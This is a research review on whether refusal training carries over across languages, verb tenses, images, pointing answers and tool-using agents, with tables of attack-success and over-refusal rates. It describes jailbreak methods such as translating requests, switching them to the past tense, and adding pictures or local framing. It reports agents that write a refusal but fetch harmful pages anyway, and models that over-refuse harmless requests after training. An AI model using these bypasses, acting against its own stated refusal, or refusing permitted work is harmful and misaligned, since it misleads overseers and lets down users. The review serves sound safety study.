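To make harmful requests in so many languages, they first replaced the dangerous words in an English request with a label such as "illicit substance". A language model could translate this template without refusing, because nothing in it was harmful. They then replaced the label with a dangerous item to make a harmful request, or with a harmless item to make an innocent request in almost the same words. The training set came from 2,000 English requests and the main test from 200 others.

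Refusals made up about 10.5% of the training mix in the first stage. Helpful answers to harmless requests from the safety data made up another 16%, and general conversations and tasks made up the rest. If the refusals were spread evenly across languages, refusals in each language made up only about 0.24% of the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 7B, which trained on a sample of 400,000 examples, would then have had roughly 900 refusals per language. Apertus 8B, a Swiss model, would have had about 4,700.

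The models then went through DPO on pairs of their own answers. The table shows the percentage of attacks using translated requests that succeeded before and after both stages.

| Model | 43 trained languages, before | After | 16 untrained languages, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2 | 1.1 | 11.0 | 2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3 | 2.8 | 15.1 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 | 2.1 |

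These averages exclude English. Llama improved almost as much in languages with no refusal examples as in languages with hundreds. Thai refusals made up far less than 5% of this data, yet attack success in Thai fell from 20.2% to 1.6%. This is evidence against any rule that refusals in each language must make up several per cent of the data, at least when the data also contains refusals in dozens of other languages.

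Zulu and Hausa, neither of which was in the training data, were exceptions to these averages. Attack success on Apertus fell only from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu and from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa. It averaged 1.4% in the other languages left out of training, close to the 1.1% in the languages included. Three African languages that were in the training data (Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba) all ended between 1.2% and 1.4%, even though two of them had started above 25%. Refusal training may therefore need to include examples in some of the languages that a model handles poorly.

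Olmo's attack success rate in Amharic instead rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, although Amharic was one of the 44 training languages. Olmo may originally have written too little usable Amharic to give a harmful answer, and training on hundreds of thousands of other examples may have improved its Amharic without making it refuse reliably. A low attack success rate before training therefore does not always show that a model has learned to refuse.

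The experiment doesn't show how many of the 44 languages were necessary. Neuwinger and colleagues did not compare this training with training on an English-only version of the same data, or vary the number of examples per language. All the models had also received some safety training from their developers.

Neuwinger and colleagues also ran MultiJail on a Llama 3.1 8B model that Krasnodębska and colleagues had released. Its average attack success rate outside English was 0.0%, compared with 3.3% for Meta's original. Eight of the nine languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, were not among the 12 in the European dataset. Refusal transferred well to these languages, but the dataset contains only harmful requests, so the model was not trained to distinguish them from harmless ones.

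### Refusing harmless requests

Krasnodębska and colleagues did not test over-refusal. Their only harmless open-ended requests were 50 short writing tasks per language, and a judge rated how well the models answered them.

Neuwinger and colleagues measured over-refusal with the harmless versions of their templates. Llama refused 4.5% of these requests before supervised fine-tuning and 14.1% after it. DPO lowered the rate to 5.3%, probably because most of the preference pairs taught the model to answer harmless requests. They list pair counts only for Apertus, for which more than 90% of the pairs were of this kind. Apertus started at 10.3% and finished at 6.3%.

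Olmo's over-refusal rose from 2.7% to 19.8% overall. In Swahili it rose from 0.3% to 45.1%, but in English it barely changed, from 10.3% to 10.1%, so testing only in English would have missed the increase. Much of the apparent safety gain outside English may therefore have come from the model refusing more requests of every kind.

Llama's over-refusal depended partly on whether a language was in the training data. The published rates imply that it rose from 4.0% to 6.8% in the untrained languages but barely changed in the trained ones, from 4.6% to 4.8%. Llama learned to refuse harmful requests equally well in both groups, so training examples in a language may have mainly helped it recognise harmless requests. However, the difference is small, and Olmo showed more over-refusal in the trained languages.

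These rates may also be too high. When fluent speakers checked a sample of the requests, they agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones, so some of the refusals counted as mistakes were probably reasonable. The judge also counted hedged or partial answers as refusals, and many of the extra refusals after supervised fine-tuning were answers like these.

### English tests of released models

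Neuwinger and colleagues used the same data to test released models without further training. The table shows attack success on the 200 original English requests, average attack success on their translations, and over-refusal on harmless versions, all in per cent.

| Model | English | Translated | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 31.8 |
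| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 5.3 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 4.6 |

Olmo refused every English request but gave harmful answers to about one in seven translated ones. Llama and Gemma both did worse in English than in translation on this test, but on a second set of 500 requests, Gemma's attack success rate rose from 0.8% in English to 3.2% in translation. A model's English score is therefore a poor predictor of how it will behave in other languages.

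Qwen's results show that a model can refuse consistently across about 60 languages without refusing many harmless requests, although its over-refusal was higher on the second set, at 17%. They don't show how many refusal examples Qwen needed in each language, which would require knowing its training data.

Translation also misses some of what users might ask. Neuwinger and colleagues made another set of requests that mentioned local groups, events and institutions. When the rest of the wording was the same, the two models they tested failed to refuse the local versions about as often as the generic ones, but often for different requests. When a model failed to refuse only one of the two versions, it was the local one about 45% of the time. Developers who translate English refusals into Thai may therefore also need examples about Thailand, even if the model already refuses the translated requests.

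### Training methods that need no written refusals

Refusal may also transfer better if training explicitly connects a low-resource language to English. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this by using one model as both teacher and student. The student gets a harmful request in, for example, Bengali. The teacher gets the same request in both Bengali and English, with an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. Training then moves the student's next-token predictions closer to the teacher's.

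The method needs translated requests but no written answers. It works only if the model already refuses well in English, because the teacher has no other source of safe answers.

Qin and colleagues gave more weight to the tokens most likely to decide whether an answer is a refusal. Before scaling, the weight of each token is

w = (1 − H) · (1 − p).

Here H is the teacher's uncertainty about the next token, scaled from 0 to 1, and p is the probability the student gives to the teacher's preferred token. The weight is therefore highest when H and p are both low, as may happen at the start of a response to a request that the teacher would refuse and the student would answer.

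The models were trained on English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and tested in ten languages. Swahili had no training examples, and the results there for Llama 3 8B depended heavily on the training method. Attack success in Swahili fell from 69.5% to 6.0% when the model trained on the teacher's answers and to 4.1% when it trained on the student's, but only to 53.3% with ordinary DPO on the same four languages and to 50.8% with supervised fine-tuning.

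The comparison may overstate the new method's advantage. In Javanese, which was also left out of training, DPO reduced attack success from 39.4% to 6.7%, close to the 5.1% from self-distillation on the student's answers. Supervised fine-tuning cut the model's score on a multilingual knowledge test from 48% to 18%, so better settings might have improved the older methods' results.

Self-distillation worked less well on Qwen3 8B, where the attack success rate in Swahili fell only from 94.9% to 63.8%. Qin and colleagues count invalid answers as successful attacks, and these made up 57.1 of the 63.8 points, while unsafe answers made up the other 6.7. Most of the remaining failures occurred because Qwen could not write usable Swahili, which a few more refusal examples would not fix.

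Neuwinger and colleagues found an attack success rate of only 4.3% for Llama 3.1 8B on the Bengali, Swahili and Javanese parts of MultiJail. In tests by Qin and colleagues, the previous version, Llama 3 8B, averaged about 41% on the same three languages. Different judges and scoring rules may also help explain this gap.

For models that reason before answering, the language of the reasoning may matter too. Al Sahili's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”* describes a five-week project with a small model that reasons in the user's language. The model's average safety score across five languages, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.374 to 0.660 after safety training on about 1,000 English examples. Translating the requests raised it to 0.805, and translating the reasoning as well raised it to 0.826. Most of the gain from multilingual data therefore came from translating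 the requests. Al Sahili doesn't report whether the multilingual sets were larger than the English one, so some of that gain may have come from extra data.

### The missing dose-response curve

No published study appears to measure refusal in one language at several amounts of training data in that language while holding the other training data fixed. Krasnodębska and colleagues report results for zero and 2,889 pairs per language. Neuwinger and colleagues compare languages with no refusal examples to languages with roughly 900 or 4,700, depending on the model. There are no comparable refusal figures between zero and several hundred examples, the range where instruction following improved.

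*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares different styles of answer using safety sets of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 examples. At every size, models trained only on explanations of why a request was harmful refused fewer harmless requests than models trained on refusal statements. This suggests that the content of the examples can matter as much as their number, but the study doesn't vary how many are in each language.

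*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) proposes that a model could fail in a language because pretraining gave it too little text to recognise the harm, or because safety training gave it too few refusals. The study did not vary either amount, and it calls for controlled comparisons of both.

The 70B Llama model would suit this experiment. Attacks in Slovenian succeeded 19.8% of the time without Slovenian pairs and 1.5% with the full 12-language set, so the rate has plenty of room to fall. Adding 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 Slovenian pairs to the same English data would show how quickly it does. Repeating the runs with more English data would show whether the number of Slovenian pairs matters or their share of the data. The 8B model would be less informative, because English data alone already lowered its Slovenian attack success rate to 2.1%.

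### Losing refusal after harmless training

A model that refuses well in a language may stop doing so after more training. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned six small chat models for one pass on 1,000 harmless examples in one of nine languages. The examples had the same content in every language and were unrelated to safety.

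The effect on refusal varied widely. Gemma 3 1B originally complied with 30% of harmful English requests. After training on harmless examples, it complied with 66% if the examples were in English, 72% if in Portuguese and 77% if in Hindi. Training on the Portuguese examples raised its compliance with harmful Portuguese requests from 18% to 60%. A gentler training setting reduced the increases but did not prevent them.

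After training on Portuguese, the larger Gemma 3 4B complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests as before. But training in languages other than English generally made it refuse more English requests. A developer who adapted it for Portuguese users and tested its safety only in English could therefore miss the problem.

Other models became less compliant. One of them, Qwen3 0.6B, also became less willing to answer harmless requests, so it may have got worse overall. All six models had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and Hawkins and colleagues found smaller changes in the larger ones, so the figures may overstate the risk for bigger models. Knowledge scores did not reliably predict the changes in refusal.

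A thousand harmless examples can therefore undo some of the earlier safety training, even though they don't contradict it. Developers could include refusals in the later training data, as Neuwinger and colleagues did by mixing refusals with general tasks.

In *Lost in Refusal* (2026), researchers mixed refusals into harmless multilingual data and kept Swahili out of training. They used one safety classifier to label all the answers, and they caution that an answer it flags may not contain usable harmful information. For Korean, they therefore also measured how often the classifier flagged answers to harmless prompts, and had people read answers without knowing which version of the model had written them. These checks help because fine-tuning can change how a model writes, which might make a classifier flag more of its answers even if they are no more dangerous.

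## Changes of tense, length, medium and setting

Training a model to refuse in some languages often makes it refuse in others. Users can also change the tense of a request, attach a long document or a picture, or ask the model to take actions instead of writing text. For some of these changes, researchers have varied the training mixture more directly than they have for any single language.

### Refusals in the past tense

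In their dilution experiment, Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried to stop GPT-3.5 Turbo from answering harmful requests in the past tense. Their 394 refusals all used the same one-line answer and covered 50 harmful requests, and they kept 50 others for testing. The totals below are calculated from the published shares. Attack success was measured on past-tense requests and judged by GPT-4.

| Past-tense share | Refusals | Ordinary conversations | Total | Attack success | Over-refusal |
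|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 394 | 19,306 | 19,700 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 394 | 7,486 | 7,880 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 394 | 3,546 | 3,940 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 394 | 919 | 1,313 | 0% | 61% |

Attacks succeeded on 24% of requests in the most diluted of the four fine-tuning runs and on almost none in the other three, so the count isn't the only thing that matters. With 50 test requests, 24% is 12 requests and 2% is one, so the first gap is large, but the differences among the last three rows are not meaningful.

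Over-refusal rose steadily with the share of past-tense refusals. At 30%, the model refused most of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Attack success may therefore have fallen partly because the model became more willing to refuse anything. The study did not include a run with 394 present-tense refusals in the same mixtures, which would have shown how large this effect was. The 2% run is the best evidence that the model learned something specific about the past tense, because attack success fell by 50 points while over-refusal rose by only three points.

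In *ASGuard*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) repeated the fine-tuning with the 5% and 30% mixtures on four open models. They used a harder set of harmless requests to measure over-refusal, so their over-refusal rates are high even before fine-tuning. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Attack success: before | 5% share | 30% share | Over-refusal: before | 5% share | 30% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
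| Llama 3.1 8B | 42 | 21 | 3 | 28.9 | 50.8 | 80.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51 | 47 | 0 | 12.9 | 38.8 | 98.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38 | 0 | 0 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 94.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 28 | 21 | 8 | 43.5 | 57.9 | 91.8 |

The 5% share that worked for GPT-3.5 Turbo barely helped Qwen. Over-refusal rose by 14 to 26 points in every model, while attack success fell by anywhere from 4 to 38 points. Gemma, which had the largest fall in attack success, also dropped from 72% to 43% on a general knowledge test.

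Park and colleagues' own method temporarily adjusts a few of the model's components during fine-tuning, so that the model learns to refuse without relying on them. It cut the success rate of attacks on Llama to 8%, but over-refusal still more than doubled, to 67%.

These are old models, and newer ones are generally harder to attack. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that three recent Anthropic models resisted most automated attacks, though none resisted every kind.

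### Why tense is harder than language

Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that a model represents the same idea similarly in different languages, while different tenses need distinct representations. This can only be part of the explanation, because a model must also keep track of which language it is reading to reply in it, yet refusal often carries over between languages anyway. Whether refusal carries over should depend on whether the model treats the difference as a reason to answer.

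Changing the tense of a request sometimes changes whether an assistant should answer it. A question about how people committed a crime in the past often comes from a student or a journalist, and a good assistant should usually answer it. Translating a request into Thai gives no comparable evidence of the user's purpose, so in the terms of domain adaptation theory, it leaves the correct decision unchanged. A model that ignored tense would either help with some disguised harmful requests or refuse some real questions about history.

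Results for the future tense fit this account. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports that the models it tested gave safe responses to 57.2% of future-tense requests but only 15.6% of past-tense ones. If unfamiliar grammar were the whole problem, future-tense requests should have drawn unsafe responses about as often as past-tense ones. Andriushchenko and Flammarion raise another possibility, that the refusal data may have contained more requests about future or hypothetical events. Neither explanation can be ruled out without access to that data.

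The pattern also appeared in OpenAI's early reasoning models. Summaries of their reasoning often acknowledged that a request might be harmful, but the models then answered it because it was about the past. Park and colleagues found a small set of components in each open model that contributed to the weakness. Switching them off lowered attack success by 4 to 13 points, but it stayed above two thirds of its earlier level in every model, so those components can't be the only cause.

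This may also explain why training on past-tense refusals made the model refuse so many harmless questions. All 394 past-tense examples taught it to refuse, and the study added no harmless past-tense questions on the same subjects to teach it when to answer. Ordinary conversations made the model more willing to answer in general, but they did little to help it tell a history question from a disguised request for instructions.

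### Very long inputs

Most of the evidence on long documents concerns helpfulness. Developers usually train a model on long texts during pretraining so that it can process longer inputs, then fine-tune it on mostly short conversations. This leaves open whether the model can still follow instructions about a whole book.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on short examples alone caused significant losses in the long-input skills that the model had gained in pretraining. Meta then used earlier versions of Llama 3 to write examples of about 16,000 to 128,000 tokens, which covered questions about documents, summaries and work on code repositories. Making these 0.1% of the fine-tuning data gave the best balance between short and long tasks.

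That share may be larger than it sounds. If it is a share of examples, one example in a thousand is long. If the long examples average 64,000 tokens and the short ones 500, the long ones supply about 11% of all tokens, so the share of examples and the share of tokens can differ a hundredfold. For languages, the two shares are usually close, because a Thai chat is about as long as an English one.

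*How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) found that fine-tuning needed no long examples. Its model, ProLong, did best on long tasks after fine-tuning on UltraChat, a set of short conversations. Mixing in synthetic long examples at several ratios did not help, even when a much larger model wrote them. A follow-up, *Cache Me If You Can* (2025), fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B base model on two short datasets and produced an assistant almost as good as Meta's own.

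At the other extreme, *LongSkywork* (2024) reports the best results when the final fine-tuning stage was 80% long examples and 20% ordinary ones. But the model had already been through a stage of ordinary fine-tuning, so long examples made up less than 80% of its fine-tuning overall.

The best share of long examples therefore ranged from zero to 80%. Pretraining probably explains some of this range, since ProLong was trained on a great deal of long text before fine-tuning, but Llama 3 was also trained on long text and still got worse at long tasks. Meta's fine-tuning may have been extensive enough to erase skills that survived ProLong's shorter run, although no one has compared the two recipes directly. Later stages may need fewer long examples. Meta used only short examples for DPO and saw no harm, provided the model was already good at long tasks.

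None of these mixture experiments measured refusal. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of a small reasoning model. Both refused every harmful request that appeared in full within a long input, but they refused less reliably when they had to infer the harmful aim from fragments scattered through the text. For these models, length was less of an obstacle to refusal than having to infer the user's aim.

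### Requests with pictures

A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, is usually built by joining an image encoder to a chat model that has already learned to refuse, then training the combined model to answer questions about images. Refusal carries over badly to requests that include pictures. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, found that LLaVA-1.5 7B, an open vision-language model, answered about 6% of harmful requests in plain text but 87% of harmful requests about harmless pictures.

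To test whether refusal learned from text alone carries over to pictures, researchers fine-tuned a model on text-only safety examples and 5,000 of its ordinary training examples. The model answered none of the plain harmful text requests but 85% of the harmful requests about pictures. When the researchers replaced the text-only safety examples with VLGuard, their own set of about 3,000 examples based on 2,000 pictures, the model answered only 0.9% of the harmful requests about pictures.

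Zong and colleagues also combined VLGuard with different amounts of ordinary data, so readers can compare runs in which the same safety examples make up very different shares of the data.

| Training data | Harmful requests about pictures answered | Harmless text questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 87.5% | 91.2% |
| VLGuard alone | 0.5% | 41.6% |
| VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary examples | 0.9% | 80.8% |
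| VLGuard and the full original training set | 0.9% | 82.4% |

VLGuard made up more than a third of the data in the third row and about 0.3% in the last, yet the two models behaved almost identically. In the past-tense result, by contrast, dilution to 2% let a quarter of attacks through. The comparison between rows is imperfect because the model in the last row learned about images and refusal in the same run, while the others learned refusal afterwards. Still, a share of 0.3% was clearly enough. Over-refusal also depended little on the share once the model had some ordinary examples.

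Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, got a very different result using refusals unrelated to harm. They took 2,000 harmless questions about medical images, replaced the answers with "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with your request", and added 5,000 ordinary examples, so refusals made up 28.6% of the data. Training LLaVA-1.5 7B on this mix cut the success rate of one set of image-based attacks from 96% to 6%. The model still answered nearly all the ordinary questions, so it was not refusing at random. Wang and colleagues conclude that the original model could already recognise harmful requests but had learned to answer whenever there was a picture.

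They then added refusals of the same kind to the model's full training set of 665,000 examples. Attack success was 59% when refusals made up 2% of the set (about 13,000) and 60% when they made up 5% (about 33,000). The model was far less safe than before, even though it was trained on more than six times as many refusals.

The content of the refusals probably explains why share mattered here and not for VLGuard. Every VLGuard refusal responds to something harmful, and the ordinary training data contains few answers to harmful requests, so adding more of it does little to counteract those refusals. Refusals of harmless medical questions teach the model nothing about harm. They can make it more likely to refuse in general, but thousands of ordinary answers counteract that effect. With enough data for comparison, the model may also learn a narrower rule, such as refusing questions about medical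 images. Even the small run showed some sign of this, as the model afterwards refused about 12% of harmless requests in a set that included many image descriptions.

Other details of VLGuard mattered surprisingly little. Wang and colleagues swapped its harmful pictures for unrelated ones, cut the explanations from its refusals, and removed its harmless requests. The attack success rate stayed close to zero in nearly every case.

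### How few picture refusals are enough?

Zong and colleagues trained on 100 to 2,000 safety examples, with a fixed amount of ordinary data. A small number of safety examples improved refusal of plain harmful requests, and more examples helped against a common trick for bypassing refusal. But the tests they describe for this comparison used only text, so the results do not show how many examples the model needed for pictures. In a separate test, training on 500 of their pictures was enough to stop the model responding to images that raised privacy concerns, even when they left out all privacy examples.

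*SafeCoT* (2025) reduced its unsafe picture examples from 2,030 to 100 and always added an equal number of general ones. This kept the unsafe share at 50% while the count changed, which the dilution experiments cannot do. The results suggest that very little data may be enough to improve safety. Models that learned to reason briefly before deciding did better than models trained on bare refusals, which tended to over-refuse.

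The smallest sample sizes come from a method that uses the model's internal representations to detect harmful requests. *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* (2025) reports that attack success on LLaVA-1.5 7B in the VLGuard test fell from 93% to 10% with five training samples, and to 4% with 20. Since so few samples could hardly teach a model what harm is, the model must already have represented most of the relevant differences between harmful and harmless requests.

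*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that attaching a blank image made some models refuse more and others refuse less. When a model's refusal rate clearly changed for both harmful and harmless requests, it moved in the same direction for both. A lower attack success rate on requests with pictures may therefore reflect a general shift towards refusing, which is another reason to measure over-refusal with pictures as well as with text.

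### Answers that point instead of speak

The form of the answer can change too. Some vision-language models can mark a place in a picture with a point or a box, which a robot or another program can act on. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, put the same harmful questions about pictures to five models, asking once for a written answer and once for a location. The models refused directly harmful requests 63% of the time when asked for a written answer and 19% when asked for a location. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest gap, refusing 94% of the written requests and 74% of the location requests.

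They then fine-tuned two open models on 120 to 300 refusals, with 1,400 to 2,200 harmless requests and 1,548 ordinary pointing tasks. Refusals made up between 3% and 9% of each mixture. In Qwen3-VL 8B, one version of this training raised refusal of harmful pointing requests from 10% to 97%. On robot-safety requests, a kind of harm that was not in the training data, refusal rose from 5% to 69%.

Over-refusal stayed at or below 5.3% on harmless requests similar to the training data, although it rose from 15% to 25% on a separate test. This is much less over-refusal than the past-tense refusals caused at similar shares. Shayegani and colleagues had included harmless requests that closely resembled the harmful ones, and when they left these out, the model refused every harmless pointing request in one of the tests. Over-refusal therefore depends both on the share of refusals and on whether the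 harmless examples show the model how harmless requests differ from harmful ones.

Refusal carried over from pointing requests to written ones, but not the other way. After training on written refusals alone, Qwen refused 2% of directly harmful pointing requests, fewer than before. After training on pointing refusals alone, it refused 94% of pointing requests and 96% of written ones. The first run used 20 refusals and the second used 100, so the comparison is uneven, though 20 were enough to improve written refusal. The ordinary pointing tasks may also have lowered pointing refusal in the first run, since each one trained the model to comply when asked for a location.

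### Models that use tools

An *agent* is a model that can take actions through tools, such as searching the web or sending money. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared how five open models handled harmful requests in chat and when they had tools for finance, healthcare, education or law. Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of the requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. Command R 7B had the lowest rate, but it used tools for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. Its rate was therefore low more because it rarely used tools than because it judged the requests well.

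The prompts for agents also named specific tools, so the wording changed along with the setting. Adding safety reminders to the prompt could narrow the gap. With them, Gemma 3 27B's rate fell from 25% to 3%, but Qwen3 14B's only from 63% to 39%.

Some agents may fail to refuse partly because they have no clear way to do so. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-5, used as plain tool-calling agents, refused none of the harmful tasks in a standard test. Giving them a refusal tool and a step for considering safety raised their refusal rate to over 90% without training. But a way to refuse is not always enough. Shayegani and colleagues told models they could refuse by returning meaningless coordinates instead of pointing, and most models still complied with most harmful requests.

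Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, tested whether training on written refusals alone could change what an agent does. They fine-tuned seven open models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with answers, none of which involved tools. They then checked whether the models would fetch a web page to help with a harmful request, as most of them usually did before training.

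The training clearly worked for three models. Harmful tool calls fell by 20 points in Llama 3.1 8B, 55 in Hermes 3 8B and 62 in Mistral Nemo 12B, and all three still used the tool for at least 95% of harmless requests. The other four results are hard to interpret. Llama 3.2 3B also made fewer harmless tool calls, two models stopped making them altogether, and Qwen2.5 7B produced repeated fragments of tool calls. Each result comes from a single run, so zero-shot transfer to tools is possible but far from dependable.

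A written refusal is also an unreliable sign that an agent has not acted on a harmful request. In about a third of the harmful tool calls that Nawal and colleagues recorded before this training, the model wrote a refusal in the same response but fetched the page anyway.

Training on refusals from the agent setting should be more reliable, but researchers have not yet measured how much of this training agents need. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) compared training mixtures for agents that operate a computer. An agent trained only to finish tasks avoided harm in 6.7% of attacks. Adding examples of handling risks during a task raised this only to 13%, though it also made the agent better at ordinary tasks. The mixture with the best overall balance also included outright refusals, which mainly taught the agent when to stop.

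Examples in the prompt can have a similar effect without training. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents a conversation history of harmful tool requests and short refusals. With 20 such exchanges, the agents behaved safely in 90–99% of cases on one test, but they also became less useful.

*HazardArena* (2026) used a much larger share, training robot-control models on equal numbers of refusals and safe demonstrations. One model's rate of completed hazardous actions fell from 22% to 1%, and it could still do the safe tasks. Refusal was less reliable when the safe and unsafe versions of a task involved similar movements and differed only in the role of an object or person. Even when refusals make up half of its data, a model could learn what dangerous scenes usually look like without learning what makes them dangerous.

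## What released models show

Companies have trained many assistants on data in several languages, and outside researchers can test how well those assistants refuse. These tests cover far more models and languages than the controlled experiments. But developers rarely publish how many of their safety examples are in Thai or Yoruba, so a model that refuses well in Thai may have been trained on thousands of Thai refusals or none. The tests can therefore show where trained behaviour weakens, but not how much data would have prevented it.

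### What developers have published

Meta's researchers wrote in their 2024 report on Llama 3 that safety knowledge in English did not readily transfer to other languages. Some languages benefited from transfer, while others needed more data of their own.

Krasnodębska and colleagues found that English data alone restored most of the refusal behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B, but the model may have kept much of Meta's earlier multilingual safety training.

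Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives more recent figures, combined across tests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Without a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message), 94.67% of the model's responses to harmful requests were harmless, and it refused none of the harmless requests. With the system prompt from Anthropic's claude.ai website, it gave harmless responses to 99.53% of harmful requests and refused 0.34% of harmless ones.

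A combined rate can hide poor performance in one language. If a model failed on 30% of harmful requests in one language and 1% in each of the other six, its overall rate of harmless responses would still be about 95%. The overall failure rate in the claude.ai result was 0.47%, so if each language had the same number of requests, the failure rate in any one language was at most about 3.3%. The model without a system prompt refused no harmless requests overall, so it refused none in any of the seven languages.

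*Section 8*, a third party's summary of Anthropic's card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, also mentions minimal differences among the same seven languages. But all seven have plenty of text online, so these results are a poor guide to languages such as Yoruba.

Models can also help people differently in different languages. Anthropic analysed more than 300,000 anonymised conversations and found that the values its models expressed differed systematically between languages, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*.

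### Large gaps in older models

Independent researchers have tested rarer languages and often found much larger gaps. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) tested 18 languages in four groups, from those with the most training text (such as English and Chinese) to those with the least (such as Yoruba, Zulu and Scottish Gaelic). They translated 385 harmful requests with Google Translate and gave them to three small models from 2024. Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse about 8% of requests in the first group and nearly 80% in the last. Qwen2.5 7B failed to refuse about 55% in the last group, and Aya Expanse 8B about 35%.

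The writing system mattered too. Llama failed to refuse 15% of requests in the usual Hindi script but 99% of the same requests in Latin letters. Many people type Hindi in Latin letters, so a developer who adds Hindi examples only in the usual script may miss their requests.

These rates overstate how often the models gave harmful help. Ifebi and colleagues counted every answer that their classifier did not label a refusal, so a fluent but irrelevant answer counted as a successful attack. The same Llama model averaged only 16% in the tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, although they used different requests and a different judge.

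Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, found a large drop in refusals in a more capable model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers. Each figure comes from only 14 requests. Faruna also detected refusals mainly by searching for English phrases such as "I cannot", so a refusal written in Yoruba could count as compliance.

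The requests differed in framing as well as language. The English ones were blunt questions, while many of the others presented the same aim as folklore, history or fiction. Results from *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggest that this kind of difference can matter a great deal. *TukaBench* adapted 100 standard harmful requests to African settings, for example by naming local exams in a request about cheating, and tested both versions in English and seven African languages. The adapted requests raised GPT-4o's rate of harmful answers from 3% to 23% in English and from 22% to 35% in Amharic. Comparing plain English requests with culturally framed Hausa ones could therefore make the effect of language look much larger than it is.

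### Answers that are neither harmful nor refusals

A model that doesn't understand a request may neither refuse it nor help with it. In *Lost in Translation?*, Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) recorded refusals and harmful answers separately, so this third outcome can be counted. They translated 280 requests into five Indian languages and had fluent students correct the translations. The table shows average results for gpt-oss-20B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 32B, in per cent. The last column gives the share of responses that were neither refusals nor harmful answers.

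| Language | Refused | Harmful answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.3 | 4.7 | 56.0 |
| Hindi | 43.8 | 6.1 | 50.1 |
| Marathi | 40.7 | 10.4 | 48.9 |
| Assamese | 29.9 | 10.2 | 59.9 |
| Gujarati | 22.0 | 22.0 | 56.0 |
| Kannada | 21.4 | 21.1 | 57.5 |

The models refused slightly more often in Hindi than in English, but they gave harmful answers more than four times as often in Gujarati and Kannada as in English. The gap with English depends heavily on the language.

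When someone asked in Kannada for help with a phishing email, one model replied with facts about the Kannada language and the region's silk. Shukla and colleagues treat such answers as a sign that safety training breaks down outside English. They say these answers are much less common in English, but their figures put the share at 56% in both English and Gujarati. The share may be high partly because half of the requests came from a benchmark for models that accept images as well as text. Shukla and colleagues note that these requests mostly produced irrelevant or invented answers.

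Akinode and colleagues labelled this third outcome directly, calling an answer a *deflection* if it neither gave harmful help nor refused. Across 16 models, the average refusal rate fell from 78.1% in English to 62.7% in six African languages. Deflections rose from 6.1% to 20.1%, while harmful answers rose only from 15.8% to 17.2%, so deflections accounted for most of the drop in refusals.

Whether there is a safety gap between languages can depend on the measure. GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to 39.9% of the English requests and 38.1% of the African-language ones, so by that measure it was no less safe in African languages. But Ifebi and colleagues counted every answer other than a refusal as a failure, which gives a failure rate of 43.7% in English and 82.2% in African languages.

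Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 21.9% of the English requests, which it presumably understood, so some deflections may be deliberate attempts to steer the user towards something safer. A deflection in Igbo could be either that or a failure to understand the request.

### Newer models

The models that Akinode and colleagues tested span several generations. The table shows some of their results in per cent.

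| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, African languages | Refused, English | Refused, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 39.9 | 38.1 | 56.3 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o | 16.5 | 23.5 | 79.0 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8 | 9.3 | 90.7 | 83.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9 | 32.6 | 81.0 | 43.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9 | 7.5 | 80.7 | 79.9 |
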